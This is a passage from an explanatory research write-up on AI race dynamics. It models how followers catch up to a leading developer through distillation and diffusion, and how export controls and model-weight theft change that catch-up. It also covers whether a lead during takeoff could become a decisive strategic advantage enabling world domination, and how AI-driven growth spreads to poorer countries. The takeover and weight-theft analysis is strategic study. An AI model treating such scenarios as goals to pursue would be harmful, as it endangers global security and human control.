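These results depend on the assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, immediately and without compute. Followers probably do need compute to use what they learn. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come from the reinforcement learning itself, in which the model practises tasks with answers a computer can check. A speaker in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* likewise argues that the US should cut off China's access to American computing power, because China still needs it for the parts of training that distillation cannot replace.

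If diffusion speeds up and slows down with the follower's research capacity, export controls would be more effective than Gan's results suggest. In the simple version, a chip shortage that slowed both diffusion and the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 16, compared with 13.8 if it slowed only the follower's own research. However, a long mutual pause would be less stable, because growing compute would also speed up diffusion. After two years, the catch-up time would have fallen to 3.9 months instead of 5.7.

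Diffusion also takes time, partly because a new training run takes about three months, by Epoch AI's estimate. With a three-month delay, the follower would keep its old pace for three months after the leader halts, because it would still be absorbing earlier advances. It would then take twice as long as usual to close the remaining three months of a six-month lead, so it would catch up in nine months instead of 12. For catch-up to take 12 months despite the delay, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress instead of 80%.

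With a delay of this kind, a leader could also gain time by keeping its models private for longer. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held new models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of newer models to learn from. In the delayed version of Gan's model, the true lag would gradually grow by six months. The lag between released models would stay the same, because the American releases would also come six months later. Followers that learn from leaked research or stolen secrets would lose less.

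The catch-up time depends even more on how quickly diffusion fades near the frontier. If diffusion supplied the same amount of progress every month until the follower caught up, the catch-up time would equal the raw lead of six months. If diffusion stopped helping once the follower was within one month of the leader, the follower would have to close the remaining gap with its own research, and catching up would take 15 months.

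| How diffusion works | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Closes a fixed share of the gap each month | 12 months |
| The same, with a three-month delay | 9 months |
| Adds a fixed amount each month until the follower draws level | 6 months |
| Stops helping when the follower is one month behind | 15 months |

All four rows use the simple version of the model, with a six-month lead and diffusion supplying 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. Changing how diffusion works affects the catch-up time more than halving the diffusion rate does in Gan's simulation.

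The evidence is thin on whether diffusion weakens as a follower nears the frontier. A White House memorandum from April 2026 stated that models built by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the originals, which would fit diffusion that stops short of the frontier. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. But a follower could match or beat the leader at one skill because of its own training after distillation, so the example does not show that diffusion stays at full strength up to the frontier.

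The catch-up formula would not apply if a follower stole the weights of the paused leader's best model, because the follower would catch up immediately, whatever its own research speed. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after American companies build it. The project suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the US with a larger lead at that stage than racing would.

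## Does fast catch-up stop one developer from pulling away during takeoff?

Fast catch-up keeps the follower only a short time behind the leader, but the capability gap can still grow if the leader is accelerating. A six-month lag is a small gap in capability early in a takeoff, but near the end it can amount to most of the takeoff's total progress.

In Gan's 18-month scenario, capability runs from 0 (AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain). The leader's capability after t months is

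F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.4922 × (2^(t/12) − 1)].

Growing compute doubles the speed of research every year, and better AI makes research up to ten times as productive. By the end, the leader is advancing 28 times as fast as at the start. It takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and three months to cover the second. The next table shows how this acceleration affects followers whose lag never changes.

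| Constant lag | Gap when takeoff starts | Follower's capability when the leader finishes | Gap when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A follower would have to be only ten days behind to end within 0.1 of the leader. A slower takeoff helps only modestly. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, with the same growth in compute, a follower six months behind ends at 0.40 instead of 0.29.

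How much the gap grows depends on the scale used to measure capability. If Gan had measured it in months of the leader's progress, a constant lag would be a constant gap by definition. But the growth on Gan's scale also reflects a real difference, because a higher value means more productive research. At the start, research is 14% more productive with the leader's AI than with the AI of a follower six months behind. At the end, it is five times as productive.

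### Three ways to follow an accelerating leader

A follower's lag stays constant only under some conditions. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's compute always has what the leader had six months earlier. If it learns nothing from the leader, it stays exactly six months behind.

Other followers start with the same lag but progress differently. Gan's standard follower combines slow research of its own with diffusion. A follower with as much compute as the leader can accelerate through its own AI. Running Gan's equations for each gives these results:

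| How the follower progresses | Capability when the leader finishes | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, half the leader's compute | 0.29 | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| Slow own research, diffusion rate of 10.6% a month | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.8 months |
| Slow own research, diffusion rate of 21.3% a month | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.7 months |
| Own research, equal compute | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.9 months |

The lag shrinks in three of the four cases, but the gap grows in all of them. Diffusion closes a share of the gap, so it speeds the follower up only after the gap has widened. The standard follower would need a diffusion rate of more than 500% a month to match the leader's final speed without letting the gap grow.

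The follower with equal compute does best because its research speeds up for the same reasons as the leader's. Gan's standard follower has so little compute that its own research would not even get it to 0 by the time the leader finished. An American company is therefore less likely to pull away from its American rivals, whose compute is closer to its own, than from Chinese developers.

The follower with equal compute still reaches 1 less than two months after the leader, and the one with a constant lag reaches it six months after. A large gap at the end therefore matters only if the leader can use it before the follower catches up, or can keep accelerating.

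### When a lead becomes a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage big enough for complete world domination. His answer depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the lag between projects. If takeoff takes days and the second project is months behind, the first will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If takeoff takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years, as in Gan's scenario, could produce either outcome.

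Bostrom thought the leader might gain a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff, because progress should accelerate after a crossover point. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on his book, describes this as the point when AI starts to do much of the work of improving AI. In the group's next discussion, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving about as fast as the leader. A leader would then have little chance to pull away until its own AI was doing most of the work of improving it.

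In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI improvements would stay with the project that made them. Yudkowsky expected that they mostly would, because an AI with a different design could not easily use them and a self-improving AI could use each gain to find the next. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that developers would trade or copy, so the whole field would advance together.

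Since then, the evidence has favoured Hanson on copying. Developers now use broadly similar designs and can distil one another's models. But copying takes months, and a developer can keep its best AI private, so Yudkowsky could still be right if AI improves itself quickly enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he later called the returns on reinvesting intelligence the key issue. This is roughly the question of whether the returns to software R&D are above 1.

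The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a more gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the discussion of Grace's post, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output, and after a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano also thought that others were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets by force than to let it take over, unless the change was very fast and surprised most of the world.

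Christiano's arithmetic is less reassuring now that developers have far larger budgets, and it applies to companies rather than countries. He later agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project accepted Christiano's premise but still saw a chance of at least 30% that one project would gain a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, since the best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. He argued that spying and leaks would not speed up nearly as much, so the leader could keep its discoveries secret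 for long enough.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time (*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, 2021). If the leader has 100 private ideas and its rivals gain 50 ideas a year, it is two years ahead. If general progress then speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only ten weeks. The leader can keep its lead in time only if its stock of private ideas grows as fast as general progress, which is hard if it makes just a small fraction of the discoveries.

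A commenter asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo thought that might make a better model. Using the lead in ideas would also weaken the correction, because that lead can keep growing while the lead in time shrinks. Similarly, the lag of Gan's standard follower falls from six months to just under five while its gap grows from 0.06 to 0.64.

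### Theft and close rivals in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, China starts well behind the leading American company. Early in 2027, when AI has almost automated coding, China steals the company's model weights and is then only a few months behind.

Under Gan's equations, stealing the leader's capability at about that stage would help the follower little. A theft at the start of takeoff raises the follower's final level only from 0.36 to 0.37, because the follower lacks the compute to keep up. A theft three months before the leader finishes raises it to 0.59. A thief with more compute than Gan's standard follower would gain more from an early theft.

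The AI 2027 scenario has a single leading company mainly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing in early 2024. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says that a close race now looks more likely, and that the authors could have foreseen this if they had guessed that no company would control most of the compute. Several strong companies could keep each other in check, making it less likely that one gains too much power. But Lifland thinks that if a government favoured one company, that company could still crush competitors whose AI was almost as good.

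The scenario also suggests that a lead in AI may not bring immediate military victory. The leading US AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 but spends the next two years directing the construction of robots and factories. By then China has superintelligent AI too, and the two countries make a deal. If physical construction takes years, a follower a few months behind in AI has time to respond.

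### Recent arguments about lasting dominance

Scott Alexander, another co-author, puts more weight on being first. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. A country with a temporary monopoly has a strong incentive to use it before a rival catches up, perhaps to bring about bloodless regime change. A short lag makes that incentive more urgent. Alexander had been more sceptical in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, doubting that a six-month lead could become enormous overnight when compute often limits progress.

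An advantage in compute could also lead to dominance more slowly. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a 2025 proposal for managing military competition over AI, points out that once AI can do most work, economic power will depend largely on how much AI a country can run. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that more compute lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage in chips becomes a durable lead in AI. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

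Copying the leader's AI does not directly help with this problem, because a follower with equally good software would still have fewer chips to run it on. However, Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, does not expect to see a point at which one side has permanently won.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe or stop its development. In a full-speed race, the chance is 80% if it can and 99% if both countries carry on until they finish. For a race that starts after a 24-month mutual pause, the figures are 7% and 79%. The comparison shows that a forecast of what happens after takeoff can depend more on whether the leader's advantage is decisive than on the follower's exact lag, though the probabilities themselves mean little because they rest on an assumed 75% risk from the leader alone.

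### Does copying slow the leader down or speed it up?

The calculations so far hold the leader's speed constant, no matter how quickly others copy it. In practice, fast copying could make a lead less profitable, so the leader would invest less. It could also bring rivals closer, so the leader would have to work harder to stay ahead.

Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers studied both effects in a 2001 model of economic growth. In their model, a company that is behind has to draw level before it can take the lead. Companies that are level have the strongest reason to innovate, because one improvement puts them ahead. A little imitation therefore almost always speeds up growth, because companies are level more often. Too much imitation slows growth, because innovation is no longer profitable.

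In 2005, Aghion and other colleagues found a similar pattern in the patents of British companies from 1973 to 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. This is evidence that both effects exist, but the study measured competition by profit margins, not by how fast companies copied each other. It also cannot show which side of the peak AI developers are on.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same choice for AI companies that also face a shared risk of catastrophe. Three companies compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses how much compute to spend on capability research. A company with a one-year head start over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

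| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, main case | 50% | 18 months |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months |
| Four or five companies | 95% | 15 months |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months |
| Head start doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months |
| One rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months |

In the main case, a company delays by a month only if that lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least 0.083. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. If a head start matters half as much, the threshold falls to 0.045 and takeoff takes 11 months longer.

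In this table, faster copying could either slow takeoff or speed it up. Takeoff slows from 18 months to 29 if copying halves how much a head start matters, but speeds up to 15 months if copying lets a fourth company join the race. Gan works out only the extreme case, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each company's research adds to a danger they all face equally, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. If they publish after a delay or keep some research private, part of the race returns.

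The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. Gan set how much a head start matters so that three companies would spend half their compute on research, as in the 18-month scenario. The model also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff. And the companies slow down so much without a contest because they believe full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Companies that thought the risk was small would have much less reason to slow down when others copied them.

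### Closer rivals and safety

A closer race could also make AI more dangerous without bringing it much sooner. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the first to finish wins. Having more teams, greater hostility between them, or knowledge of how capable the other teams are can each raise the risk of disaster.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that countries have less reason to take risks when they learn they are far apart in capability, and more when they learn they are closely matched. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Fast catch-up would therefore be most dangerous if it made countries nearly equal while even a slight advantage remained decisive.

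Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model how far two companies will advance their technology before they stop. Each company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and every advance increases the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though often later than a monopolist would. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, they may keep advancing until the disaster happens. The companies in this model cannot copy each other, so it shows the effects of having a rival but not of imitation.

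Evidence from AI itself is weak. The largest training runs have kept growing even though open-weight models have usually followed within months, so copying has not stopped leaders from investing. Nobody knows whether they would have invested more or less without copying. Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without enough safety testing. It notes that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but this does not show that competition kept the others from publishing.

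Competition may also change how much followers can copy. Lifland expects a close race to shorten the time between developing a model and releasing it, which would give followers newer models to learn from. A developer with a comfortable lead could instead keep its models private just as its research took off. If the leader in Gan's scenario cut off all diffusion after month 12, the standard follower would be at 0.14 instead of 0.36 when the leader finished.

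## How does convergence between countries change forecasts of world economic growth?

Slow convergence can delay the surge in world output that a model forecasts, but the delay is usually much shorter than the time poorer countries take to catch up, because the economies at the technological frontier already produce most of the world's output. Slow convergence has a far larger effect on incomes in the countries that lag behind.

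Forecasters care about world output partly because some of them define takeoff by it. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Checking historical estimates for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo found that output had nearly always accelerated this gradually. The two apparent exceptions came before 3000 BC, when records are sparse. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) and related questions gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling will come first, and a 43% chance of any four-year doubling before 2050.

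Either doubling would require much faster growth than today's. The World Bank (2026) expects the world economy to grow 2.5% this year, and at that rate output doubles in 28 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

### How fast poorer countries have caught up

Economists describe catch-up with a convergence rate, the share of an income gap that closes each year. They measure the gap on a logarithmic scale, so a country that goes from a quarter of the leader's income to half of it has closed half the gap. At a convergence rate of β, half the gap remains after

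ln 2 / β years.

That is 35 years at 2% a year, 14 years at 5% and 7 years at 10%.

The classic estimate of the convergence rate is 2% a year. Robert Barro's *Convergence and Modernization Revisited* puts it between 1.7% and 2.4%, and according to the World Bank's *Global Productivity*, most studies find 1% to 3%. But these are rates of conditional convergence, in which each country approaches the income that its own schooling, investment and institutions can support. A country with poor schools and unstable government could converge at 2% a year and remain far behind the leader.

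Unconditional convergence, in which poor countries grow faster than rich ones, is a recent development. The ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes rose fivefold from 1870 to 1990. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found that incomes were still diverging by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 but converging by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At 0.7% a year, closing half of an income gap would take 99 years.

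Part of that change came from slower growth in rich countries. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, attributes about a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to economies near the top falling back. Acemoglu and Molina, in *Converging to Converge?*, argue that Kremer and colleagues' results depend on not controlling for fixed differences between countries. Kremer and colleagues reply that controlling for them would remove the differences a study of convergence should examine, though they accept that the trend might be temporary. The trend has already weakened, and the World Bank expects that by 2028, developing economies other than China and India will have gone nearly a decade without narrowing their income gap with advanced economies.

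### A fixed lag in automation

These rates come from a period when the frontier grew slowly. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models what would happen if AI made it grow much faster. The argument has four steps:

1. A company gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. As the cost of automation falls, machines take over harder tasks.
2. Automation follows an S-shaped curve, because most tasks are of middling difficulty and only a few are very easy or very hard.
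3. Growth accelerates, because production depends less on scarce human labour. If machines can do everything, they can build more machines without waiting for people.
4. In a poorer country, wages are lower and machines cost more to finance and run, so each task becomes worth automating later.

If the cost of automation halves every h years, and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is k times worse in the poorer country, the lag is

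D = h × log₂ k years.

If costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of ten years. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the post that accompanies the model, imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle or $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The difference in wages alone would imply a lag of 15 years. The real disadvantage is smaller, because workers in poorer countries also tend to produce less per hour, often with worse equipment.

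In the main scenario, frontier growth rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and low- and middle-income countries other than China get the same boost ten years later. Latham-Proença bases the ten-year lag on research by Comin and Mestieri, who found that slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them. The 18% figure comes from another theoretical model, in which the economy invests 56% of its output.

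After 25 years, average income in the lagging countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. They miss 16 percentage points of extra annual growth for the equivalent of ten years, which lowers their income by a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. They still get much richer than they are today, because they eventually receive the full boost to growth.

The calculator also puts a value on the lost income, assuming that the same percentage gain in income is worth as much to the rich as to the poor. The last column below compares that loss with the main scenario over the same 25 years. The middle column uses the model's formula for the level at which the gap settles. With a 20-year lag, the gap takes 35 years to settle.

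| Change to the main scenario | Income without the delay, divided by income with it | Welfare loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| Lag of 20 years | 24.5 | 1.23 |
| Half of the remaining human tasks automated | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| Growth reaches 10% | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| Growth reaches 30% | 16.4 | 1.70 |
| Takeoff lasts 30 years | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| Takeoff lasts 5 years | 5.0 | 1.47 |

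The last row is misleading on its own because faster falls in the cost of automation would shorten the takeoff and the lag in the same proportion. Halving the takeoff to 7.5 years while leaving the lag at ten raises the welfare loss by about a third, but halving both lowers it by about a fifth. As in the AI takeoff models, changing one input without re-fitting the others can reverse the direction of the result.

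### A fixed lag or a fixed share of the gap

Latham-Proença's follower is always ten years behind. In most studies of convergence, a follower instead closes a fixed share of the gap each year. Nelson and Phelps (1966) set out both rules in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, but they thought a fixed lag was unrealistic because companies should adopt new techniques sooner when the profits are larger.

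Under steady growth, the two rules can't be told apart. If the frontier grows 2% a year, it is 22% more productive than a country ten years behind. If that country closes 9% of the gap each year, it also grows 2% and stays ten years behind.

If frontier growth rises to 18% a year and the follower stays ten years behind, the frontier ends up six times as productive as the follower. If the follower instead closes a fixed share of the gap each year, its growth speeds up as the gap widens. It grows as fast as the frontier once the frontier is three times as productive, and the follower is then six years behind.

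This difference depends on how the forecaster measures the gap. In Nelson and Phelps's model, the follower closes a share of the absolute difference in technology. If it instead closed 10% of the logarithmic gap each year, as in modern estimates of convergence, it would eventually settle ten years behind at any steady growth rate. The gap would take longer to open than under a fixed lag, because the follower would start absorbing new advances immediately instead of waiting ten years. In Latham-Proença's main scenario, incomes would be 3.6 times lower in year 25, compared with 4.95 times lower under a fixed lag, and the two figures would then slowly converge.

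By the same arithmetic, a follower whose growth came entirely from closing 2% of the logarithmic gap with the leader each year would settle 50 years behind. But the classic 2% figure measures how quickly countries approach their own long-run incomes, not how quickly they adopt the leader's technology, so it is not a good basis for estimating the lag for AI.

### When world output doubles

The countries that lag in this model have 5.4 billion people but an average income of only $4,200, so they produce about $23 trillion of the world's $110 trillion a year. Applying the model's growth rates to both groups, and ignoring population growth, gives the year in which world output first completes a four-year doubling:

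| Lag of poorer countries | Frontier growth reaches 18% | Frontier growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 16.2 | Year 11.6 |
| 5 years | Year 17.7 | Year 12.2 |
| 10 years | Year 19.8 | Year 12.3 |
| 20 years | Year 22.2 | Year 12.3 |

A ten-year lag delays the four-year doubling of world output by less than four years if frontier growth reaches 18%, and by about eight months if it reaches 30%. The delay is longer at 18% because growth at that rate, compounded continuously as in the model, doubles output in 3.9 years, so even a small group of slower economies can keep world output from doubling within four. The doubling then occurs only once the frontier has grown so much that the other economies hardly affect the total.

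The date changes little if the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year instead of having a fixed lag. With 18% growth and 10% of the logarithmic gap closing each year, the date is year 19.5, compared with 19.8 under a fixed lag.

The frontier's growth rate matters much more than the rate of catch-up. If frontier growth reaches only 10% a year, or if a quarter of the remaining human tasks can't be automated, world output never doubles in four years, no matter how quickly other countries catch up. None of these scenarios includes a one-year doubling, which would need growth of 100% a year.

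A takeoff requires growth to keep accelerating. Suppose the frontier's growth rate starts at 2% and doubles every three years. If all other countries accelerate at the same time, world output completes its first four-year doubling in year 11.2 and its first one-year doubling in year 15.8. If poorer countries never accelerate, these doublings finish in years 11.7 and 15.9. Slow convergence delays the four-year doubling by six months but the one-year doubling by only about one month, because the frontier produces a larger share of world output by then. This shortens the gap between the two doublings, so takeoff is slightly more abrupt by Christiano's measure when convergence is slow.

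World output may also be a late sign of takeoff. By 1700, European countries ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output did not grow much faster until the nineteenth century. AI could likewise give someone decisive military or political power before companies have built enough machines to affect world economic growth.

### What could make the lag longer or shorter

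Access to AI models probably explains little of a ten-year lag, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Using the models productively is harder than getting access to them. Coefficient Giving cites IMF research on Windows devices that found less use of language models in poorer countries. The cost of running a model for a whole company is also a bigger obstacle in those countries.

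Electricity, machinery and skilled managers are harder to obtain than AI models. A Chinese car factory that already uses robots can easily add a better one, but Zambia has no car factories and would first have to build the rest of the production line. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports a similar warning from the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if developing economies lack the right conditions.

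Shortages of capital could shrink the boost to world output as well as delay it. Latham-Proença's model has no trade or investment between countries, so the followers keep their ordinary growth of 2.5% until the boost reaches them. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026), capital moves freely between 17 regions, and each region chooses whether to adopt the most automated technology. The paper reports an earlier result from this line of work, in which transformative AI raises American output in 2050 by 71% but leaves world output nearly unchanged. Regions with cheap labour, including China, put off automation, and investment moves to the United States.

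If that is right, a forecaster can't estimate world growth by adding a boom at the frontier to normal growth elsewhere. The result depends on a milder form of AI than Latham-Proença's. In this milder form, capital's share of American income rises from 34% to 60% and people still do much of the work. Latham-Proença also counts China as part of the frontier. Moving an economy that large into the lagging group would make world output much more sensitive to the lag.

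Some countries might never receive the full boost. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post, objected that many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computers, so their adoption has been incomplete as well as late. If poorer countries could automate only half of the remaining human tasks, their extra growth would level off at about 6 percentage points instead of 16. Unlike the gap caused by a lag, the resulting income gap would keep doubling roughly every seven years. Andersen also pointed out that countries have usually caught up by exporting goods made with cheap labour, which automation could make uncompetitive.

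There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. Automation could be far more profitable than the technologies behind the historical lags, such as tractors and telephones. An AI that can advise on running a chemical plant might partly make up for a shortage of engineers. Rich countries might also regulate AI more strictly than poor ones. Latham-Proença doubts that any of this would outweigh the cost of machines and the low price of labour in poor countries.

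More fundamentally, frontier growth may never get near 18%. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a comparable jump in world output. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which AI experts expected growth of about 5% in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. At that rate, a ten-year lag would leave incomes in poorer countries about a quarter lower than without the lag, and world output would take about 14 years to double.

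The model also assumes that robots learn to do most physical work. If AI automates only office work, growth at the frontier levels off sooner, and poorer countries could specialise in the physical work that still needs people.
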